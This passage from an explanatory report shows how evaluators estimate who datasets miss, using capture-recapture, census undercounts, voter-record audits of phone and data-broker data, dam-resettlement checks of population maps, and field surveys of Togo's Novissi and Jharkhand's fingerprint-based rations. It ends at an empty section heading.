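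The table shows what happens in the town of 1,000 adults when one of these fails. The lists still have 600 and 500 people, but the number of people on both changes.

| What goes wrong | People on both lists | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 1,000 |
| The clinic refers patients to the food bank | 400 | 750 |
| People who use one service tend not to use the other | 250 | 1,200 |
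| Half the town is hard for both services to reach | 390 | 769 |
| The evaluator misses 30 true matches | 270 | 1,111 |
| The evaluator makes 30 false matches | 330 | 909 |
| A tenth of residents leave and newcomers replace them | 270 | 1,111 |

Anything that inflates the overlap, such as referrals or a shared source of information, makes the estimate too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, gives the example of a death at work. If the police and the labor inspectorate know about the death, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard too, and records it as work-related. Deaths missing from one register are then more likely to be missing from the others.

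Unequal chances can have the same effect even when neither service influences the other. In the fourth row of the table, half the town has a 90% chance of being on the clinic's register and an 80% chance of being on the food bank's list. For the other half, the chances are 30% and 20%. The easily reached half supplies 360 of the 390 shared names, so the evaluator overestimates how much of the town the lists cover. If the evaluator can tell the halves apart, perhaps because one has stable housing, estimating each separately gives the correct totals: 450 × 400 / 360 = 500 and 150 × 100 / 30 = 500.

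This estimate leaves out people who have no chance of being on either list. If another 100 adults in the town avoid both services, the counts and the estimate stay the same. An evaluator should therefore look for lists that reach people by different routes, because two datasets collected from smartphones can't be used to estimate how many people have no phone.

Missed matches have the opposite effect, because one person with two unjoined records looks like two people. If clerks misspell some groups' names more often, the estimates for those groups will be too high. Movement in and out of the population also reduces the overlap, since someone who has left can't appear on the second list. Several of these errors can occur together. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* describes two street counts in Cambodia in which movement and missed matches would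 both have inflated the result. But the counters were outreach workers, who probably returned to the same familiar places, which would have lowered the estimate.

An evaluator can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. With a third, the evaluator can check whether people on the first list appear on the second more often than they would if the lists were independent, and adjust for it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists for this reason, but found only one study that had used three. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* notes that even with three lists, researchers must assume there is no dependence involving all three at once.

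### How many people the US census misses

The US Census Bureau checks its census with the overlap method, using the census as the first list and the Post-Enumeration Survey as the second. According to the Bureau's *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (2021), interviewers make a new list of the homes in about 10,000 blocks across the country and ask people where they lived on census day, April 1, 2020. Staff then look for those people in the census records.

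The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the Bureau tries to meet the assumptions. The Bureau makes a separate list of addresses for the survey, because a home missing from a shared list would be missed by both the census and the survey. To allow for unequal chances of being counted, statisticians account for characteristics such as race and whether people rent or own. They also correct for duplicates and other wrong entries that would inflate the census count.

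The table gives the difference between the census count and the survey's estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. A minus sign means the census counted too few people. The 2020 figures come from the Census Bureau (2022), and the 2010 figures come from the same release and the Bureau's *2020 Census Data Quality Results* (2022).

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
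| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Non-Hispanic white | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| Children aged 0–4 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Renters | −1.09% | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.57% | +0.43% |

All of the 2020 errors are statistically significant. The Hispanic undercount clearly grew after 2010, but the increases for Black people and for people on reservations could be due to chance.

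The 2020 national count was 782,000 people too low, or 0.24%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But the survey also found 18.8 million omissions, people whom the census did not count correctly. The total was still close because the census also included about 7.2 million wrong entries, mostly duplicates, and 10.9 million records that the Bureau had filled in statistically. Some of the filled-in records may stand for omitted people.

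Such offsetting also hides omissions within groups. According to the National Academies, the census omitted 10.2% of Black people and 10.5% of Hispanic people, against 3.5% of non-Hispanic white people. These rates are much higher than the net undercounts and matter more to an evaluator who plans to look for particular people in census records.

The survey itself leaves out Remote Alaska and everyone in student dormitories, nursing homes and prisons. In 2020, interviewers got no interview at 16.8% of occupied addresses in the sample, up from 3.6% in 2010. During the pandemic, the Bureau extended the interviews into March 2021, when people had to remember where they had been living almost a year earlier.

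Even with separate address lists, the census and the survey may not be independent, because someone who avoids the census may avoid the survey too. One check is the Bureau's demographic analysis, which estimates the population from births, deaths, migration and Medicare enrollment. Its middle estimate is that the census undercounted children under five by 5.4%, almost twice the survey's figure. The Bureau attributes the gap to differences in method. A gap would also appear if parents who leave a baby off the census form tend to leave the baby out when an interviewer calls.

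*Capture-Recapture Estimation in the Presence of a Known Sex Ratio* describes a similar check that can replace the independence assumption for men. Statisticians use birth and death records to estimate how many men there should be for each woman. They then count women with the overlap method and use the ratio to calculate the number of men. Applied to the 1990 census, this approach gave significantly higher estimates of the undercount of Black men aged 20 and over than the usual method.

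### Subtraction inherits the census's errors

When an evaluator subtracts records from a census count, the result leaves out anyone missing from both. Suppose a Hispanic group and a non-Hispanic white group each have 1,000 adults, of whom 900 and 950 respectively have a credit file. If each group's error rate in the 2020 census also held for its adults, the census would count about 950 people in the Hispanic group and 1,016 in the white group.

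| | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic white |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adults according to the census | 950 | 1,016 |
| Adults with a file | 900 | 950 |
| Without a file, by subtraction | 50 | 66 |
| Without a file, in truth | 100 | 50 |

The Hispanic group has twice as many people without a file as the white group, but subtracting the list from the population total makes it look better off. Small errors in the population total distort the result as much as small errors in the list, and here the errors in the total go in opposite directions for the two groups.

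Brevoort and colleagues estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no file in 2010, compared with 9% of white adults, and acknowledged that the census's errors would make the true gap wider. They inferred these shares from the racial mix of each neighborhood, because credit files don't record race. The figures predate the 2025 correction, and Kambara and Luce give no new ones by group. An evaluator who can link individual records can compare coverage between groups without relying on subtraction.

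For 2020, Kambara and Luce used the Census Bureau's annual population estimates instead of the census count, so the undercounts in the table don't directly apply to the CFPB's estimate of 7.0 million adults with no credit file. But nobody knows the exact population. The Census Bureau's low and high estimates from demographic analysis, which cover all ages, are 330.7 million and 335.5 million. The difference of 4.8 million is about two thirds of the CFPB's estimate.

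### What repeat reports reveal

Some systems collect reports of events instead of lists of people, as Boston's pothole app did. New York's 311 service receives over 3 million reports a year. A neighborhood that reports few damaged trees may have few, or its residents may seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports of the same problem to separate these explanations.

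The first report establishes that the problem exists. How quickly further reports follow then depends on how readily people report it, however many other trees are damaged nearby. Liu and colleagues assume that separate people report a problem at random moments but at a steady average rate, *λ* (a Poisson process). They estimate the rate as

*λ* = further reports / total days of observation

and the average wait between a problem's start and its first report is 1/*λ*. Observation begins just after the first report, because every problem in the data has one, and counting it would make even a quiet neighborhood look responsive. It ends when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after 100 days in the main analysis.

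Suppose the city observes 100 fallen branches in each of two neighborhoods for ten days apiece, or 1,000 branch-days per neighborhood. If 50 further reports come in from the first neighborhood, its reporting rate is 0.05 per branch per day, and the average wait for a report is 20 days. If 25 come in from the second, its rate is 0.025 and the average wait is 40 days. The city can also use these rates to estimate how many problems it never hears about. At a reporting rate of *λ*, the chance that nobody reports a branch lying in the street for *T* days is e^(−*λT*). If branches lie there for 30 days before a neighbor clears them, 22% go unreported in the first neighborhood and 47% in the second.

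Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which came to 81,638 separate incidents after cleaning. They compared incidents of the same type, with trees of similar size, condition and risk. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or sidewalks, which is harder to notice, it took 111 and 221 days. The differences between census tracts were larger, with reporting rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in parts of Queens.

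Reports came faster in areas that were more densely populated and had higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Chicago's more than 900,000 reports also showed large differences between neighborhoods, although some of the links with demographic traits differed. A simple count would have misled New York City because tracts there with higher reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree.

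The researchers tested their estimates on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on August 4, 2020. They knew roughly when the damage had happened, so they could estimate how long each first report took. They sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and found a correlation of 0.88 between the groups' predicted and actual average delays. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The model can therefore show which kinds of incident take longest to be reported on average, but it can't reliably predict the delay for any one tree.

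The method requires a city to record duplicate reports, and New York's parks department does so only for the roughly 63% of requests it inspects. It also assumes that people report independently. Liu and colleagues removed repeat calls from the same person where they could identify them, and they don't recommend the method for private problems such as bedbugs, where the people affected are likely to talk to one another. About two thirds of incidents in their main model could never receive a second report, perhaps because an official had already marked the tree, so the estimated rates depend on the other third. In tracts with few incidents, the model uses information from neighboring tracts, so where almost nobody reports anything, the estimate mostly describes the places nearby.

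## How can outside records show which groups a dataset misses?

Many datasets don't record age or race, so an evaluator can't tell from the data alone which groups they cover badly. An external benchmark can supply those traits. The evaluator finds people or places that should appear in both sources, then checks whether the dataset misses them more often where the benchmark shows a higher share of older, poorer or non-white people.

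### Checking phone data against voter records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials used smartphone location data from the company SafeGraph to see where people were going. SafeGraph collected locations from about 47 million devices, through apps whose users had agreed to share them, and released hourly visit counts for over 6 million places such as shops, parks and churches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the counts to study social distancing, and several large cities relied on them to make policy. SafeGraph did not disclose which apps it used, and the counts did not include visitors' age or race.

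Coston, Guha and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested whether the counts missed some groups more than others. They define coverage for a place instead of a population:

coverage = recorded visits / true visits

Nobody knows the true number of visits to most places, but election officials know how many people vote at each polling place. The researchers took North Carolina's voter records for the November 2018 election, which show each person's age, race and precinct and whether they voted in person on election day. They used a state list to match each precinct to its polling place, and linked 539,607 voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data.

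Polling places are often churches, community centers or fire stations, which have other visitors too. To remove those visitors, the researchers subtracted the average traffic on the days before and after the election:

coverage = (devices on election day − average devices on adjacent days) / voters

Suppose SafeGraph recorded 30 devices at a church hall on election day, 8 the day before and 12 the day after. Ordinary traffic is the average of those two days, 10 devices, which leaves 20 for the election. If 1,000 people voted there, SafeGraph covered 2% of them. The researchers dropped schools because traffic there varied so much from day to day that the subtraction could give a negative number of voters.

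Next they ranked the polling places by coverage, by the share of voters over 65, and by the share of non-white voters, and calculated how closely the coverage ranking matched each of the others. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was −0.14 for voters over 65 and −0.11 for non-white voters, so coverage tended to be lower where more voters were over 65 or non-white.

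These correlations are weak, partly because the phone counts are noisy. Among polling places with about 20 extra devices, the number of voters ranged from roughly 300 to 2,300. The pattern is clearer when polling places are grouped by voters' age and race. Coverage was about 3% where voters were youngest and whitest, and 0.7% where they were oldest and least white, although the first group had only 12 polling places.

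### What the placebo test rules out

The correlations might have come from differences between polling places rather than differences in phone coverage. If younger people vote at busy community centers and older people at quiet fire stations, any ordinary visitors the subtraction missed would make coverage look higher where voters are young.

Coston and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November 2018. They used each day's phone traffic but kept the election-day data on voters, including their ages and races. Nobody was voting on those days, so a lasting difference between the buildings would produce a similar correlation, but a difference in how well SafeGraph covers voters would not.

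The correlation was lower on election day than on any of the 40 ordinary days, for both age and race. The *p*-value is the share of all 41 days with a correlation at least as low as election day's. Here it is 1/41, or about 0.024, the lowest value possible with 41 days. When the researchers put age and race into one regression, the *p*-value stayed at 0.024 for age but rose to 0.049 for race, because one ordinary day had a result at least as low as election day's.

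The placebo test can't rule out a difference that exists only on election day. Suppose the fire stations turn away ordinary visitors during voting, but the community centers stay open to everyone. The researchers would then subtract visitors who never came to the fire stations, and coverage there would look too low. They think this is unlikely because most polling places are public buildings.

The result may not apply to ordinary days, since some older people may leave their phones at home only when they vote. It also describes places rather than individuals, so the cause could be that older voters are less likely to own smartphones, or that they live in rural areas where everyone has poor reception. An official choosing where to send supplies has the same problem in both cases, because the phone data undercount visits to the places where older people go.

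### What the gap would do to testing sites and masks

A health department might put mobile testing sites where SafeGraph's data shows the most traffic. Coston and colleagues estimate that, in that ranking, a place would be about five positions too low for each additional percentage point of voters over 65, and about one position too low for each additional 1.5 points of non-white voters.

They also considered a department that hands out supplies such as masks in proportion to traffic. They split the polling places at the median for age and for race, and compared each group's share of SafeGraph's traffic with its share of actual voters.

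| Polling places with | Share by phone traffic | Share by voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter voters | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white voters | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter voters | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white voters | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Out of 1,000 masks, the places whose voters are older and less white would get about 130 instead of 210. Older people and several minority groups were also at higher risk from COVID-19.

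### Why the company's own check found no problem

SafeGraph had already compared its data with the census and called the data "well-sampled across demographic categories". It assigned each device to a home census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, based on where the device spent most nights. It then assumed that the device owners in each area had the same racial makeup as the area's residents.

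That assumption hides any gap within an area. Suppose a block group is half Black and half white, and 80 of SafeGraph's 100 devices there belong to white residents. The check would count 50 Black and 50 white owners, so it would miss that Black residents are underrepresented.

SafeGraph also added up all the areas before comparing the totals with the national population, so errors in different places could cancel out. Some block groups had four times as many devices as residents. It looked at only one trait at a time, which makes the racial gap look smaller. White people are older on average, so low coverage of older people pulls down the average for white people. In North Carolina, coverage fell by 0.028 percentage points for each additional percentage point in the share of voters over 65, and by 0.035 once Coston and colleagues accounted for race.

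### Checking data brokers against people with known traits

When a company sells information about named individuals, an evaluator can look up people one at a time. In the test of fourteen data brokers, Neumann and colleagues compared the brokers' data with the age and gender they already had for each panelist. They reported that the brokers identified gender correctly between 25.7% and 62.7% of the time, with eleven of the fourteen right less than half the time. Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those his team had measured eight years earlier. But a panel of internet users can't show how brokers treat people who are never online.

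In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) used voter records to test the data broker Experian. They drew 8,930 North Carolina voters from each of four racial and ethnic groups, with the same mix of ages in each. They sent Experian the 35,720 names and addresses and paid about $518 in total for the people's ages. The voter records already listed those ages, so the researchers could see whom Experian failed to find and whose age it got wrong.

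| Voters | No match | Match, but age wrong | Match with correct age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 23% | 51% |

The first column measures exclusion and the second measures mistreatment, and both were worse for the three minority groups. Poverty made a difference too. Experian had the correct age for 67% of white voters in the least poor fifth of zip codes and 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest fifth.

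Experian sold these data for marketing, and US law requires it to keep them separate from the data it uses for credit, housing and employment decisions. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that Experian's identity checks draw on the same source as the marketing data, but they were unable to access the identity-check service. Some people couldn't get a COVID-19 vaccine because a site used Experian to verify their identity. Equifax, another large broker, refused the researchers access once they explained the study's purpose.

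The benchmark itself leaves out everyone who hasn't registered to vote, and poorer people are less likely to register. If brokers also have less information about unregistered people, the true coverage gaps between rich and poor are probably wider than the measured ones.

### Checking population maps against dam records

Governments and aid agencies use population maps to plan clinics, roads and disaster relief. The maps divide the world into squares, often 100 meters or a kilometer wide. Mapmakers start from census totals for larger areas and use satellite images and other data to estimate how many people live in each square. Errors in the census carry over to the maps, so a census is a poor benchmark for checking the maps.

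Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, used a different kind of record. Before a large dam floods a valley, the authorities move the residents and report how many they moved. The researchers took these figures for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. They laid each reservoir's outline over population maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. They then calculated

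bias = (people on the map − people resettled) / people resettled

using totals for all the reservoirs. The bias ranged from −53% for the most accurate of five maps, WorldPop, to −84% for the least accurate, GHS-POP. The researchers concluded that even the best map missed half the rural population, and suggested that censuses might be missing more rural people than anyone had thought.

Critics objected to both conclusions. In *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out that residents may leave long before a dam is finished. One German project took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought up the settlements soon after it began. A map from ten years before completion would correctly show almost nobody there, but the study would count the former residents as missing.

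They also show that the results depend heavily on China, which has 203 of the 307 reservoirs. Without China, the bias of a map called GRUMP shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grows from −53% to −71%, so the study's advice to choose WorldPop may not hold elsewhere. Their complaint about very small settlements, such as a German site with about 13 residents, matters less for the main result. Such sites can badly distort one country's figure but barely affect the total for all the reservoirs.

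In *Reply to*, the maps' producers, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, raise a more basic problem with their models, which treat lakes and rivers as permanent. If a model uses water data from after a reservoir flooded a village, it places the villagers in nearby squares. They are in the wrong place on the map but still count toward the total. The producers estimate that reservoirs cause such errors for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

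This objection is persuasive because the study tested the maps where they were most likely to be wrong. The producers' other evidence is weaker. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that differences between the datasets largely disappear when the analysis extends five kilometers beyond the reservoirs. But maps that start from the same census could agree and still leave out everyone the census missed.

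The dam records can't show whether the census left people out or the map put them in the wrong square. The distinction matters more for a national vaccine order, which depends only on the total, than for a rescue team, which needs to know which valley people live in.

### Checking police data against a drug survey

Sometimes evaluators have to estimate the truth because no record of it exists. Police data on drug crime, for example, leave out people whose drug use never came to police attention. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used such data to decide where to patrol.

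For a benchmark, the researchers created a simulated population that matched census data on who lived in each part of Oakland. They then used a national survey on drug use to estimate each simulated resident's chance of using illegal drugs, based on age, sex, race and income. When they added up these chances for each neighborhood, estimated drug use was spread across much of the city. In police records, however, drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and many were poor. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city.

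Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial tool that predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the same neighborhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. As with New York's stop-and-frisk records, people over-represented in the data are the most likely to be harmed.

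The benchmark is itself a model that assumes people of the same age, sex, race and income are equally likely to use drugs wherever they live, so it would miss a real concentration of drug use in one neighborhood. Some people also lie in surveys, and the survey measured drug use, while police records also include dealing. These problems make the map of drug use approximate, but they would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

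### What makes a benchmark usable

A benchmark must be independent of the system it is checking. The census was independent of SafeGraph's data, but the company used the census to guess the race of its device owners, so it was largely comparing the census with itself. Independence can also disappear over time. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secretary of state's $50,000 deal to use Experian's unverified information* that Mississippi ran nearly 2 million checks of registered voters against Experian's data, partly to help determine their registration status. If officials remove voters because Experian can't confirm their addresses, the state's voter roll will become a poor benchmark for testing Experian.

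The evaluator also needs to know which population the benchmark covers and how accurately it records people's traits. The dam records cover people whom a reservoir displaced, only a fraction of the rural population. Voter records cover registered voters, and their information on race varies in quality. North Carolina asks voters for their race, but in some other states, firms that sell voter records guess it from surnames and neighborhoods. Pew Research Center (2018) found that such firms correctly identified 81% to 97% of white people, depending on the firm. Coston and colleagues cite averages from the same study of 72% for Hispanic people and 67% for Black people.

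Finally, the two sources need a field in common, such as a name, address or map location. Even then, matching can lose a lot of data. SafeGraph's matching service found 77.6% of North Carolina's polling places, but many of the matches were wrong or ambiguous. After removing those, along with the schools and the precincts they couldn't link, Coston and colleagues had 20.8% left. They then checked that the remaining voters resembled all in-person voters. In both groups, about a quarter were over 65 and about a fifth were Black.

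Someone has to redo most of this matching by hand for each state and election, which may help explain why such audits are uncommon. Abrar (2026) writes in *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems* that location data used for important decisions are still rarely evaluated systematically.

### When the benchmark misses the same people

The Columbus Free Press reports that a study by the Democracy & Power Innovation Fund found that commercial voter databases omitted or mislisted 40% of Black and Latino people, compared with 18% of white people. An evaluator who used such a database as a benchmark would measure coverage only among people who were already easier to find.

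An evaluator who knows roughly what share of each group the benchmark includes can work out how much the benchmark's own omissions matter. Suppose the benchmark includes 95% of group A and 80% of group B. If the dataset being checked includes 80% of the group A members in the benchmark and 70% of the group B members, the measured gap is 10 points.

The evaluator doesn't know how many of the people outside the benchmark are in the dataset. At worst none are, and at best it may be reasonable to assume that they are as likely to be in it as other members of their group.

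| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage among people on the benchmark | 80% | 70% |
| True coverage, if the dataset includes nobody outside the benchmark | 0.95 × 80% = 76% | 0.80 × 70% = 56% |
| True coverage, if people outside it are as likely to be included | 80% | 70% |

The true gap is therefore between 6 points (76% minus 70%) and 24 points (80% minus 56%). Group B is worse off in every case, so the evaluator can report a gap even though its size is uncertain. If the range had included zero, the evaluator would have needed better evidence.

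A second benchmark can narrow the range if people enter it in a different way. School enrollment lists, for example, include many children whose parents have never registered to vote. For people on no list, evaluators need a household survey.

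## How do field surveys find people whom a benefit system dropped or never reached?

A benefit program's records cover the people it pays and, at best, the people who applied. To find everyone else, an evaluator draws a random sample from the population the program should serve and visits those people whether or not they appear in the records. The evaluator then works out who qualifies and asks who received the benefit.

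Suppose surveyors visit 500 households in a district and find that 100 qualify for a food benefit. Of those 100, 60 receive it. Another 20 households receive it without qualifying. The exclusion error is the share of eligible households that get nothing, and the inclusion error is the share of recipients who aren't eligible:

exclusion error = 40 / 100 = 40%

inclusion error = 20 / 80 = 25%

An auditor who had only the payment records could visit the 80 recipients and find the 20 who don't qualify, but couldn't use those records to find the 40 eligible households that get nothing.

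### Choosing recipients by phone records in Togo

In April 2020 Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash program for people who had lost work in the pandemic lockdowns. People registered by phone and received about $10 every two weeks through mobile payment accounts. The program first paid informal workers around the capital. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. But it had no registry of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had no information on wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they developed to choose recipients and the surveys they used to test it.

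To train a model, the researchers first needed people whose poverty they knew. In September 2020, interviewers called a random sample of subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons, and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used the answers to give each person a proxy means test score, which estimates daily spending from easily observed facts, such as household possessions. They then trained the model to predict these scores from hundreds of measures of phone use, including when and where people made calls and how they used mobile money. The model could then estimate the poverty of millions of subscribers nobody had interviewed.

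To measure the model's errors, the researchers trained it on nine tenths of the people in the survey and used it to rank the remaining tenth. They repeated this until everyone had a rank from a model trained without their answers. The program had enough money for 29% of registrants, so they counted the poorest 29% in the survey as poor and checked how many of them were also in the 29% that the model ranked poorest. Because the two groups are the same size, each poor person the model misses leaves a place for someone who isn't poor, so the exclusion and inclusion errors are equal.

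They also simulated a nationwide program with data from 2018–2019, when interviewers visited 6,171 households and asked about spending on more than 200 items.

| How the government chooses recipients | Exclusion error, rural program | Exclusion error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
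| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the two geographic options. These are relative reductions, the smallest from 52% to 50% and the largest from 67% to 53%. The phone method was clearly better in the rural program, but nationwide it did slightly worse than paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group.

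A full registry of households would have worked better still, but none existed. In the nationwide simulation, ranking households by their assets would have missed 46% of the poor and a proxy means test 37%, compared with 50% for the phone method. The means test had an unfair advantage because the researchers calibrated and tested it on the same survey. In practice, such tests become less accurate as they age.

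Models based on phone data also become less accurate as they age. When the researchers used a model and phone data that were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, which eliminated most of the gain over geographic targeting. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019, so those people would have had no score under the older data.

### People the model could never rank

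All these error rates leave out people without phones. The 2020 survey drew its sample from phone company records. Interviewers for the 2018–2019 survey visited households with and without phones, but Aiken and colleagues dropped 2,000 of the 6,171 households from the analysis because they had given no phone number or the number showed no recent activity. The researchers reasoned that nobody without a phone could receive the money, no matter how the government chose recipients.

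That is a fair way to compare methods of choosing among phone users, but it leaves out part of the program's exclusion error. The households that gave no number were also poorer, spending an average of $1.75 per person per day, against $2.56 for those that gave one.

The researchers estimated separately how many people the rural program could have lost at each stage:

| To receive the money, a person had to | Share who did |
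|---|---|
| Have a voter card | 83–98% of adults |
| Have a phone and SIM card | 50% of rural adults; 85% of all households |
| Try to register | About 40% of voters in eligible cantons |
| Complete the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Have used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of registrants |
| Rank among the poorest | 47% of poor phone users; 61% of poor people who registered |

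About 15% of households had no phone, rising to 23% in rural areas. The household figure matters as well as the individual one because members of a household could share a handset if each had a SIM card. But a SIM card bought just to register had no call history, so the model couldn't score it. This probably explains many of the 27% of registrations that didn't match any recent phone use.

Multiplying all six rows would give the wrong answer, because the losses overlap. The 40% who tried to register, for example, are a share of all voters, including those without a phone, so multiplying by phone ownership would count the same people twice. A rough calculation can start from the voters instead. If poor voters tried and succeeded at the average rates, then out of 1,000 poor voters:

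- 404 would try to register and 291 would succeed;
- between 209 and 282 of those would have a score;
- the model would choose 61% of them, or about 130 to 170 people.

The model would misrank roughly 80 to 110 poor voters, and more than 700 would never get a rank. The assumption about average rates is crude, but Aiken and colleagues separately estimate that 35% of voters below the program's poverty threshold tried to register, which would make the unranked group larger. Improving the model could help only the misranked voters. Reaching the unranked ones would take measures such as more publicity, help with registration (which took four attempts on average) and a way to pay people without phones.

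The same gap affects the study's fairness tests. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone method was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But they tested this on heads of households with active phones, and in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether poor rural women were as likely as poor rural men to get the money. The researchers had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, which could have included people without phones, but postponed it indefinitely because of a new wave of COVID-19.

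### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

In India, households with a ration card can buy a fixed amount of grain each month from an assigned shop, at 80–90% below the market price. Shopkeepers can profit by keeping some of the grain and selling it at full price. To stop this, in August 2016 the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint from whoever collected a household's food. The household first had to link its card to at least one member's number in Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID system. In most shops, a device then compared the customer's fingerprint with the one in the central Aadhaar database.

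This is automated identity matching. The software only checks whether a fingerprint belongs to the person on record and makes no prediction about the household. But a family with no linked number drops out much as a borrower does when a lender can't match their files.

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state to introduce the devices in random order. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 got them early and 45 served as a control group. The researchers chose three shops in each sub-district and ten households per shop from the government's list of cardholders. They interviewed 97% of these households at least once, asked what food they had received each month, and compared the answers with records of how much grain the state had sent to the shops.

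The list dated from an eligibility exercise in 2015, so a household stayed in the sample even if it later stopped collecting food or lost its card. Interviewing customers at the shops would have missed those families. However, the list included only cardholders, so the study measures who was dropped but misses eligible families who never got a card.

The average household received about as much food with the fingerprint check as without it. But the share of households that got nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, from 15% in the control group. That increase is only weakly significant for the whole sample, but the effect is much clearer among the 23% of households with no linked Aadhaar number, whose chance of getting any food fell by 10 percentage points. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest.

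Without the control group, a survey would have found that about 17% of households got nothing, and the researchers might have blamed the fingerprint check for all of it. Other surveys ask people why they went without. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a 2019 survey across much of India in which 1.5% of people reported losing food rations because of problems with Aadhaar and 3.2% for other reasons. Such surveys cost less than a randomized trial, but they depend on people knowing why the shop turned them away.

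In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the devices' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, which it called reconciliation. If the records showed that a shop had not handed out all its grain, the state assumed that the rest was still in stock and sent less. Many shopkeepers had probably sold the grain already, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that an additional 1.2–1.7 million people received nothing that month. Adding the roughly 300,000 who lost access because of the fingerprint requirement, they conclude that 1.5–2 million people lost access to their food at some point.

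Most of that total therefore comes from how the state used the records rather than from failed identity checks. That larger share is also less certain. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no control group and compared each month with the earlier trend. They also had to extrapolate to districts they hadn't surveyed, and the range reflects two assumptions about when those districts got their devices.

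The devices' logs would have been a poor guide to any of this, since households reported receiving less grain than the logs recorded. Customers had a reason to sign for more than they got, because the shop's next delivery depended on how much it appeared to have handed out.

### Tracing deleted ration cards

Between October 2016 and May 2018, officials deleted 144,161 ration cards in the study districts, or 6% of the total. That was three times the proportion they had removed in the previous two years. The state government presented the deletions as a purge of fake cards.

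The researchers drew their sample of cards before the deletions, so they could see which ones were later deleted and check whether each belonged to a real household. They counted a household as fake, or a "ghost", only if interviewers couldn't find it after at least two attempts and two neighbors confirmed that it didn't exist. The Wire reports that 213 of the 3,901 sampled cards had been deleted, and only 26 of those were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households.

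Treating the 213 cards as a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Even at the low end of that range, more than four in five deletions affected real families. Across all the deleted cards, 88% is about 127,000 households. Officials had deleted 36% of the cards without a linked Aadhaar number but only 2% of the linked ones. Unlinked cards were more likely to be fake, but fakes were so rare that a rule targeting unlinked cards mostly affected real people.

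The researchers checked only whether each household existed, not whether it was eligible, so some of the 187 may have been too well off to qualify. Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, who had studied the same reform, argue in Ideas for India that these would be a small minority, since most households in rural Jharkhand are eligible and the deletions had little to do with eligibility. They add that officials didn't tell the cardholders about the deletions or give a reason for them.

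Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district, died in September 2017 after her family had lost its rations. The government blamed malaria, while activists and neighbors said she had been asking for rice that the family didn't have. According to The Wire, the state's food minister confirmed that officials had canceled the family's ration card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar.

### The dispute over the Jharkhand results

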